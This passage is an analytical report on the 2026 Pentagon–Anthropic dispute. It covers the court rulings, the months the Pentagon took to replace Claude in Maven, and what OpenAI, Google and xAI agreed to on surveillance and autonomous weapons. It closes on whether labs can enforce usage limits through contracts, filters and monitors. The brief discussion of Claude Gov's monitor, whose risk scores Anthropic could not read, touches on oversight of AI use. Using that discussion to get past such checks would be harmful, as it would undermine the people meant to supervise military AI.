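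Both rulings stand because they concern different government actions under different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, and only that court may review an exclusion under § 4713. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same four-page memorandum, so it is odd if only one was retaliation for speech. Part of the explanation is that Lin was also reviewing the two posts of February 27, which contain the most hostile language.

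Anthropic therefore cannot supply Claude to the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic may still sell to military contractors for work that isn't for the Pentagon, and to other federal agencies. Those agencies may still turn it down for lawful reasons. In practice the exclusion may spread further. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company whose engineers use Claude on both civilian and military projects may find it easier to drop Claude than to keep the projects separate.

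On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, and no decision had been reported by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are weak evidence for the forecast, because full courts rehear very few cases and we don't know how many similar requests this court turned down. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself lift the exclusion.

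The position in California is less clear. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26, and both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's final ruling has made that appeal largely irrelevant. No appeal from the final ruling had been reported by early December. Bot Mutiny, citing *WIRED*, reports that both rulings could face years of appeals.

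### What the next lab would risk

Before 2026, a lab that refused the Pentagon's terms could expect to lose a contract. Now it also risks a designation. Its expected loss from refusing is *C* + *pL*, where *C* is the value of the contract, *p* is the chance of a designation, and *L* is the other business it would lose if designated. For example, if the contract is worth $200 million and the other business $1 billion, the expected loss is $360 million at the 16% chance that prediction markets gave a designation shortly before the February deadline. If the next lab thinks the chance is 80%, the greater threat raises its expected loss to $1 billion for the same contract.

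Evidence from the California case suggests that *L* can be large. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government replied that the company's revenue and valuation had grown since. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction blocked most of the measures during those months. Anthropic is also an interested party, and its estimate describes a scenario that did not happen and covers far more than the exclusion now in force.

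If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives and another lab refuses, the Pentagon can exclude that lab from its own contracts and from its contractors' Pentagon work. Refusing quietly would not prevent this, since the majority based the exclusion on the refusal itself. Refusing in public may even be safer, because Lin's ruling protects speech and so gives a company that has explained its limits openly a better claim against wider retaliation than one that refused in a private email. Google sells the Pentagon cloud computing as well as AI, so it has more to lose than a lab with a single product, though the Pentagon would also find Google harder to remove.

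The ruling also makes the timing of a refusal more important. A lab that stays out of military work from the start has no Pentagon revenue to lose, and even Thayer accepts its right to stay out. A lab that signs now and wants to add a limit when its contract is up for renewal faces the choice Henderson described. Labs with doubts therefore have a reason to refuse early, before the military depends on them, although that is when they have the least bargaining power.

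If the full court adopts Henderson's reading instead, the Pentagon could still reject a lab's terms and buy elsewhere, but it could not use § 4713 against a company just for insisting on those terms openly. A lab's loss from refusing would then be closer to the value of the contract. To bar a contractor, the Pentagon would have to use its ordinary procedures, which normally include notice and a chance to respond.

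The worst outcome for a lab would be a defeat in Washington and a reversal of Lin's ruling. Trump's order to every agency could then take effect again, and a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon could also lose its sales to the Treasury or the Department of Energy. Even then, Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties would probably not return, since the government has conceded that the order had no legal basis. But contractors afraid of the Pentagon may drop a disfavoured lab without a lawful order, and courts can't easily stop them.

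## How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The exclusion forced the Pentagon to find another company's model for the classified systems where Claude had been the only one, a task Hegseth had implied would be easy. In February 2026 an official admitted to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. Emil Michael later recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, 2026).

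### Removing Claude during a war

Trump and Hegseth had each allowed up to six months for the change. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to take Anthropic's products off "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That made the deadline September 1.

The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after the ban, and the military used Claude in it, according to a CBS News report cited in Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026). Although the Pentagon had declared Claude a danger to national security, the president's order let it keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for sorting and analysing military intelligence. In late May, about three months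 into the war, the military still relied heavily on Claude there for classified operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

Changing the model itself is quick. "It's simple to swap out the models," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But a new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network, and staff have to rebuild the workflows that depended on Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Staff also have to learn where the new model goes wrong, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

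Palantir had little ready to replace Claude when the ban came. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said on March 12 that its products were integrated with Anthropic's models and would "probably" work with others in the future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Five days later, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran work off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

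New suppliers signed contracts much faster than the Pentagon could install their models. OpenAI had an agreement within hours. On May 1 the Pentagon signed with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), to put their models on classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). The Marine Corps gave up Claude early, but that does not show it had a working replacement. One of its colonels said on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

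| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | OpenAI agrees to supply the classified networks | 0 |
| March 20 | The Marine Corps rules out Claude in Maven | 21 |
| May 1 | Seven companies sign classified agreements | 63 |
| May 25 | Press report of heavy reliance on Claude in Maven | 87 |
| September 10 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved | 195 |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

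### When Claude left Maven

Michael told reporters on September 10 that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the figure as 90% of the classified AI workload. It is unclear from Michael's quoted remark whether he was counting systems, users or queries.

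The BBC's sources reportedly said Claude was still in Maven at the end of September, which is hard to reconcile with "months ago". On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. The Pentagon missed its deadline because Claude was in so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story. The summary puts the delay at about two months, but October 5 is only five weeks after the deadline. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) gives a delay of more than a month, which fits the dates better, and says nobody had explained the delay.

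Michael had reason to make the change look quick, since he had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memorandum against it. But both accounts could be true. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that people who build applications on the company's software choose which models to use (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). So the new models may have taken over most of the work in Maven by early summer while some users kept choosing Claude until the Pentagon removed it.

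If so, Michael's date is the better guide to how quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude, because substitution depends on when a replacement first works rather than when the last copy of the old model disappears. The military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven in late May, so the change there almost certainly wasn't complete before then, and "months ago" in September suggests July at the latest. That means Claude was replaced in Maven about three to five months after the ban.

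Sankar told CBS on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. His company, Palantir, sells the ability to switch between models, so he would be unlikely to say that switching had gone badly. Palantir was still working with Anthropic at the start of November, though (Constantin, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, 2026). The exclusion permits this outside Pentagon work.

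### How good the replacements are

The Pentagon began comparing models at the start of March. According to The Star, the Pentagon recruited 25 "power users", or heavy users of its AI tools, from five regional commands. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official said the models answered the same prompts differently, and that adapting the prompt to each model improved the results. Some users had expected to prefer Claude, but they resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. The official would not share scores or rankings.

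Less resistance than expected is weak evidence of quality, and 25 people is a small sample. If users had no preference between the two models, chance would produce a split of 17 to 8 or wider about one time in nine. The users also knew that the defence secretary had ordered Claude's removal, which may have discouraged complaints.

In September Michael went much further, saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He may have reported users' views accurately, but the comparison was probably unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of a product it was removing, so its users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude from the previous winter. To measure what the Pentagon lost through the refusal, one would have to compare ChatGPT with the Claude that users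 would have had by September if Anthropic had stayed.

The opposite testimony is no better as evidence. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude would be just as slow under those restrictions. GenAI.mil is also a poor place to look for Claude's replacement, because talks about putting Claude there had failed. The platform offered only Gemini until the Pentagon announced on August 31 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, by which time it had 1.7 million users, according to Fortune (2026).

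The government's behaviour is better evidence that Anthropic still had something its rivals lacked. On April 7 the company announced a project to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The California court cites news reports from later that month that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to deploy the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June agencies were urgently asking for new AI tools but the White House was giving them no guidance. In late August, Judge Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

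Agencies that thought a rival's model was just as good would have had little reason to deal with a company the president had told them to drop. The substitutes seem to have been worse for some months, at least in cybersecurity. Michael said in May that talks with Anthropic were on hold because of its lawsuit, and that he expected rivals to release models with "similar capabilities" every month or two. If he was right, a lab whose model is well ahead can refuse the government's terms and still keep it as a customer, but only until other labs catch up. Neither of Anthropic's limits covers defensive cybersecurity, so the demand for Mythos does not show that the Pentagon would have trouble finding another model for surveillance.

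### A range for delay and capability

For general classified work, the delay before a substitute was working was probably between two and seven months. Two months is about the shortest plausible delay, given Stanley's estimate in March and the agreements of May 1, and the last use of Claude ended at seven months. For Maven, probably the most important system, the delay was around four months. The substitute's relative capability is much harder to estimate because nobody has published a measurement. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 times the current Claude's capability is a guess that allows for a replacement somewhat worse or, as Michael claims, somewhat better.

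The Pentagon did find suppliers, so the chance of substitution for general work can be set at 100%. The use avoided over 36 months is then *T* − *r*(*T* − *D*):

| Assumption | Delay (*D*) | Relative capability (*r*) | Use avoided | Share of 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast change, better model | 2 months | 1.1 | −1.4 months | −4% |
| Michael's account of Maven, equal model | 4 months | 1.0 | 4 months | 11% |
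| Slowest change, weaker model | 7 months | 0.9 | 9.9 months | 28% |

A difference of 0.1 in relative capability changes the result by about three months, nearly as long as the whole delay in Maven. The Pentagon's unpublished test results therefore matter almost as much as the disputed dates.

The Pentagon lost little or none of its general work because it kept Claude running until a replacement was ready. The table would apply to the two refused uses only if they moved to a new supplier the way the general work did, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

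Claude does not seem to have been used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn told Scientific American that the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot than an agent, in a few tightly controlled places, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Sankar said AI was not picking the targets. In a March interview with Mathews (2026), Karp said there was never a sense of domestic use. Sankar and Karp both sell to the Pentagon, but if they are right, the Pentagon replaced a tool for reading and summarising, and OpenAI and xAI had no surveillance programme or autonomous weapon to take over.

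Building a weapon system from scratch would probably take well over seven months, but a surveillance system could take less. Sankar listed Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron among those the Pentagon now uses, and an agency that already holds the records could run Nemotron on them without using Maven.

The seven months also partly reflect Hegseth's decision to punish Anthropic by dropping Claude entirely. He could have kept Claude for the work Anthropic accepted and bought a second model for everything else. That would have taken less time, because the Pentagon would have needed only one working substitute on the classified networks and would not have had to rebuild hundreds of workflows that Anthropic was happy to support.

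The next lab to refuse will probably cause a shorter delay, because the Pentagon now has several models on its classified networks. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. If OpenAI withdrew, a Maven user could switch to Grok or Gemini, perhaps on the same day. Anthropic was the only supplier in place when it refused, and no lab is likely to have that advantage again soon.

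The Pentagon could produce better data on general work without much difficulty. It knows when each classified system first ran a replacement, and it could have users compare current models without knowing which was which. The senior official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon might publish its final evaluation.

To learn whether replacing Claude enabled the uses it refused, someone outside the Pentagon would need to see what its staff ask the models to do. An inspector general or a congressional committee could request the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor recorded. If they show that users tried to search Americans' records in bulk before the ban, and the replacements' logs show such searches succeeding afterwards, then Claude's refusal had been preventing some searches that its replacements allowed. If neither set of records contains any such attempts, the refusal had nothing to prevent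 during that period. For weapons, investigators could check the approvals that the Pentagon's directive requires to see whether any approved system relies on a language model, and which company made it.

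## What the other labs agreed to

The companies whose models replaced Claude had all accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" clause. Their contracts still differ in their wording on surveillance and weapons, so Anthropic's refusal could have changed its rivals' terms even though it did not stop them from selling. Most of the contract text is secret, so this is hard to check.

### What the released contracts contain

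The best evidence comes from more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments to them. All four original contracts contain a provision on sharing information, so the Pentagon seems to have started with similar terms for Anthropic and its rivals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the labs have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own models.

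Only one of the released contracts, which OpenAI signed on February 27, covers a classified deployment. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts. The Pentagon blacked out large parts of the released documents, including everything in OpenAI's classified contract under a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models".

The Pentagon left that passage legible in an earlier version of the contract. It defines mission models as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number on February 6. OpenAI says that the released text was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when OpenAI objected.

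The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marks it as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version. He or she took this back hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and eventually said it was not final. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the phrase appears in any "active" contract, which would be true even if the phrase had appeared in a contract that was later replaced. OpenAI's denial is broader. The company says it never agreed to such language. The most likely explanation is that somebody released the wrong file, but only the signed text of February 6 could confirm that.

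Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. But a model that refused one request in a thousand would also have a minimal refusal rate, and that one request might be for bulk surveillance. Either way, the draft shows that the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI for fewer refusals at least three weeks before it broke with Anthropic.

### xAI, Google and the suppliers added in May

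xAI signed first. A defence official confirmed its agreement for classified systems in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), published on February 23. According to another official who spoke to Axios, the company was content with "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Neither side has published the contract or described any wording on surveillance or weapons. If it contains none, the only limit on how the Pentagon uses Grok is the law as the Pentagon reads it.

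Google signed its deal with the Pentagon on Monday, April 27, by amending an existing contract, Tom's Hardware reported. The text is also secret, but The Information obtained parts of it, which The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quote. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agreed that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that act autonomously, which includes choosing their targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

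Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" has no legal force. The phrase discourages such use, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and the order to fire. The wording also leaves unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, Google has not even discouraged mass surveillance that an official supervises.

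Google did withdraw from one military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms, on February 11. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that an internal ethics review came first. Google was therefore willing to supply a general model that the Pentagon might use in similar work, even though it would not build this particular weapons technology. More than 580 of its employees had asked it to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could never find out how the military used its models.

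On May 1 the Pentagon named seven suppliers for its classified networks and added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The other seven are SpaceX (for xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight and permits "lawful operational use", but gives no further terms. In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details beyond that phrase.

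| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Permitted uses | Wording on surveillance and weapons | Who interprets it | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By February 23 | "All lawful use" | None reported | The Pentagon, as far as anyone outside knows | No |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | "All lawful purposes" | Limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy | The Pentagon first, though OpenAI says it can block uses | Excerpts and a redacted contract |
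| Google | April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" either without appropriate oversight | The Pentagon, with no veto for Google | Only leaked passages |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection | Announced May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | None reported | The Pentagon, as far as anyone outside knows | No |

### OpenAI's February wording

OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract the day after signing. Fortune had reported that the government was willing to include OpenAI's red lines, and the clauses do address them. But almost every limit refers to laws and policies that already bind the Pentagon.

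The surveillance clause prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, an executive order on intelligence and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. A surveillance programme violates the clause only if it is unconstrained. If the Pentagon monitored a million Americans under a written procedure, for a stated foreign intelligence purpose, with a log of every search, it could reasonably call the programme constrained, even though most people would consider it mass surveillance.

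The clause also covers only "private information". Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on the bulk collection of Americans' public information, which, according to Axios, includes location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. The Pentagon refused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the military can use public information only for authorised national security missions, a condition that does not limit how many people a search covers.

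The published text of the clause limits only "monitoring", although Axios described it as limiting collection. Intelligence agencies give such words special meanings. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, explains that officials say an agency "gathers" data when it builds a database and "collects" it only when someone searches the database. The Pentagon could similarly claim that storing a person's records isn't monitoring them. The legal term "U.S. persons" covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, so it excludes a foreign student living in Ohio.

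The weapons clause may prohibit nothing. It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgment, a looser standard than human control, and the guest post's writers knew of no statute that specifically regulates autonomous weapons.

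OpenAI's stronger argument is that it supplies its models only through the cloud, while an autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The guest post answers that an AI in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks this is unrealistic because militaries want autonomous drones mainly to evade jamming, which would also cut a drone off from a model in the cloud. He is probably right about drones, but a cloud model could still choose targets and order strikes. Barak expects that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets.

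### The March amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement on March 2, three days after signing it. The published additions concern surveillance only:

| | February 27 | March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | "Unconstrained monitoring" | Intentional "domestic surveillance", including "deliberate tracking" |
| Data | "Private information" | Also personal data "commercially acquired" |
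| Link to the law | "As consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |
| NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | No published wording | OpenAI says they may not use its models without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Limited only where law or policy requires human control | No published change |

The amendment made a real difference. Suppose the Pentagon buys location records for a million phones and asks the model which owners attended a protest. In February, the Pentagon could have argued that the records were not private because anyone could buy them. The amendment it agreed to in March prohibits "deliberate tracking" of Americans with bought data.

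Now suppose it searches the same records for people who met a suspected foreign agent. Nearly all the phones belong to Americans, and the model has to examine every one. The Pentagon could say that it was deliberately tracking only the agent and that the Americans were incidental. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) warns that the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless domestic surveillance is defined to cover such incidental results. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called it a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, used a similar qualifier in 2013. When a senator asked him whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, he answered "Not wittingly". Snowden's leaks soon showed that the NSA did so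 routinely.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" to have a model compile dossiers on Americans from government and commercial databases. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't neutral, but the published text contains no definition that would prove him wrong.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is the hardest to interpret. Taken literally, the rest of the sentence is stricter than Anthropic's limit, since it bans the intentional surveillance of even one American. The Pentagon probably did not mean that, because the government may lawfully wiretap an American suspected of spying if a court approves. The phrase presumably exempts lawful surveillance of this kind. If it exempts all lawful surveillance, the sentence bans only what was already illegal. Tillipman notes that the phrase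 could also reinforce the ban, but she thinks it lets the Pentagon decide what the ban means.

OpenAI has a good reply in the next sentence of the amendment, which records the Pentagon's understanding that the limit covers bought data. The Pentagon considers buying such data lawful, so that sentence would achieve little if the ban covered only illegal acts. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, which would favour OpenAI. But a court would rule long after the surveillance happened, and until then the Pentagon would act on its own reading.

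Excluding the intelligence agencies may matter more than any of this wording. They include the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' location data, and the NSA, which once collected their phone records in bulk. OpenAI could show that the contract excludes them by publishing the clause, but it says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" the exclusion, and the clauses it has published do not contain it. Carson doubts that the contract contains it, because a ban would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that a real exclusion would be in the contract.

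### If the law or the Pentagon's policy changes

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen its limits because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for only one authority, the January 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite for the requirement that the military test such systems. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. If Hegseth rewrote the directive, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 testing rules, but the Pentagon could argue that the new policy governs when a human must be in control.

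The surveillance clauses are even weaker on this point. They refer to the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress has amended many times, and "applicable laws" would normally mean the laws in force when the Pentagon acts. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, said the company meant "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed". A lawyer consulted for the guest post doubted that the contract would work that way. The unpublished part of the contract might contain a sentence that fixes the law as of signing, but OpenAI has not quoted one.

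Even a sentence like that would not freeze how officials interpret the law, as the secret reading behind the NSA's phone records programme showed.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI claims its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. OpenAI relies partly on protections outside the wording, such as filters it runs itself, cleared staff who work with the military, and a right to terminate. On the wording, it says the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. Sam Altman admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and, when asked, said he was worried about a later dispute over what is legal.

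Tech Policy Press draws the opposite conclusion from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose": officials must think some mass surveillance is legal. That doesn't quite follow, because Hegseth objected to vendors setting any limits. But the Pentagon also refused Anthropic's specific request to rule out the bulk collection of public information, which suggests it wanted to keep that option.

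OpenAI's officials may have misunderstood the law they were relying on. When a user on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan answered that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But The Intercept points to a declassified 2022 intelligence report describing how the government, including the Pentagon, collects such data. Anyone who thought the practice was illegal would have seen little danger in "all lawful purposes" and little need for the February wording to mention purchased data. To explain the deal, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI either knew the limits were empty and wanted them for publicity, or understood its contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan's answer makes the second explanation more believable.

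Barak gave a more personal defence in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He would have preferred AI companies to work on science and health before weapons or spying, and he hoped that if somebody had to do that work, it would not be his own company. He thinks critics focus too much on the "legalese". In his view, a contract matters because it records a shared understanding of what the models are for, but what matters most is whether OpenAI can build safeguards that work. He welcomed the exclusion of the intelligence agencies and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any change to it. He acknowledged that the deal does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners.

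He fears surveillance as much as many of the deal's critics do. In one example, AI agents replace the staff of the tax authority, and its leaders then use them to investigate political enemies. Each agent might behave properly without detecting why it had received a particular person's file. He hopes the publicity around OpenAI's deal will lead the industry to measure and report such risks as it does those of biological weapons.

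Barak is right that exact wording matters less between parties that trust each other. Zvi, who is far more critical of the deal, also thinks the deal depends more on trust than on its terms. But Anthropic and the Pentagon had a shared understanding in July 2025, and by that autumn officials were asking Anthropic to give it up. Wording matters most when one side changes its mind like this. According to Tillipman, Altman has since told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." OpenAI would therefore have to enforce its understanding through the contract or its own filters.

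### Whether Anthropic's refusal changed the terms

The terms loosened over the year as a whole. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reported that when OpenAI won the contract in 2025, it said the military would have to follow its usage policies, which prohibited developing weapons. Anthropic's original contract had no "all lawful use" clause either, and Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls such explicit language unusual in defence contracts. By May 2026, all eight suppliers that the Pentagon had announced for its classified networks had accepted a version of the clause.

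Anthropic's public refusal probably did not cause that change. Hegseth demanded the clause from every supplier on January 9, and Axios reported in mid-February that the Pentagon was pressing all four labs to accept it. xAI had signed before Hegseth met Amodei. Transformer reported that by then Michael was also claiming that OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle.

The private dispute is harder to rule out as a cause. Officials had asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, before Hegseth made it a general rule. If Anthropic's resistance persuaded him that every contract needed the clause, it made everyone's terms worse. But he may have wanted the clause anyway, as part of a strategy that put speed ahead of other concerns.

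There is better evidence that the refusal improved OpenAI's terms in March. Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, including the employees' open letter and the boycott of ChatGPT. The amendment's timing fits this explanation, and its content fits even better. It added bought data, which OpenAI's first text had left out and which was one of the points on which Anthropic and the Pentagon had failed to agree. OpenAI's managers might have noticed the gap themselves, but they would have had less reason to fix it within three days if Anthropic had not just lost its contract over the same issue.

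Anthropic may also have helped with the February text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* cites a person familiar with the talks, who said the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic included some language Anthropic had proposed, though the company thought the Pentagon could still set the limits aside. Zvi argues that OpenAI then accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless, and cites Jeremy Lewin, an administration official, as confirming it. If so, OpenAI benefited from a competitor's months of bargaining. Altman's comments in The Decoder don't settle this, because he said he did not know the details of Anthropic's offer.

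Anthropic's refusal also had a drawback, because it rushed OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon. Before the break, OpenAI was "not close" to a classified deal, and it says it had stayed out of such work because its safeguards were not ready. The Pentagon then sped up the talks because it might need a replacement for Claude. Without the dispute, OpenAI might have entered the classified networks months later, with more time to negotiate. The March amendment partly repaired the text that both sides had written in a hurry.

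The fight with Anthropic may have made Google's terms worse. An official had told Axios that the fight was a useful way to "set the tone" for talks with the other labs, and Google signed two months after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The sentence denying Google a veto echoes Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted one. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could now argue that refusing the clause carried serious legal and business risks. Yet Google had dropped its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology in February 2025, a year before the break, so it might have accepted weak limits anyway. Google also apparently did not get the improvement OpenAI had won on bought data, since none of the leaked wording mentions it.

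So the refusal probably didn't change the basic permission. It probably improved OpenAI's surveillance wording and may have weakened Google's. The improvement is modest because the Pentagon still decides what counts as intentional surveillance.

Dated drafts could show whether this is right. If Google's January drafts contained firm prohibitions that became "should not" after February 27, Anthropic's punishment probably weakened them. If the wording was soft from the start, the punishment did not weaken it. The Pentagon's final February offer to Anthropic would show whether OpenAI's contract reused any of Anthropic's sentences. The language Michael sent Amodei on March 4 would show whether the Pentagon was offering Anthropic the wording it had given OpenAI two days earlier. Internal messages about the January memorandum could show whether Hegseth wrote the general rule because of Anthropic.

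In her letter, Warren asked Hegseth for many of these documents by July 20, including the full terms for all eight suppliers and every change proposed during the negotiations. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these suppliers narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1.

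## Whether a lab can enforce its limits after the model is delivered

The wording of a limit matters little if the lab can't tell when the Pentagon crosses it. To enforce a limit, a lab has to detect a forbidden use and then stop it, or at least impose consequences for it. A contract is the simplest tool. A lab can also train its model to refuse certain requests, filter requests as they arrive, keep the model on servers it controls, or send engineers to work beside the military's users. Anthropic relied almost entirely on its contract, while OpenAI says it also has several of the other tools.

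### What a contract does by itself

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". The company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the government disputed neither point.

Claude Gov's monitor did not help Anthropic enforce its limits, because Anthropic could not read the monitor's risk scores. If an analyst had asked Claude to profile everyone at a protest, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but Anthropic would not have known.

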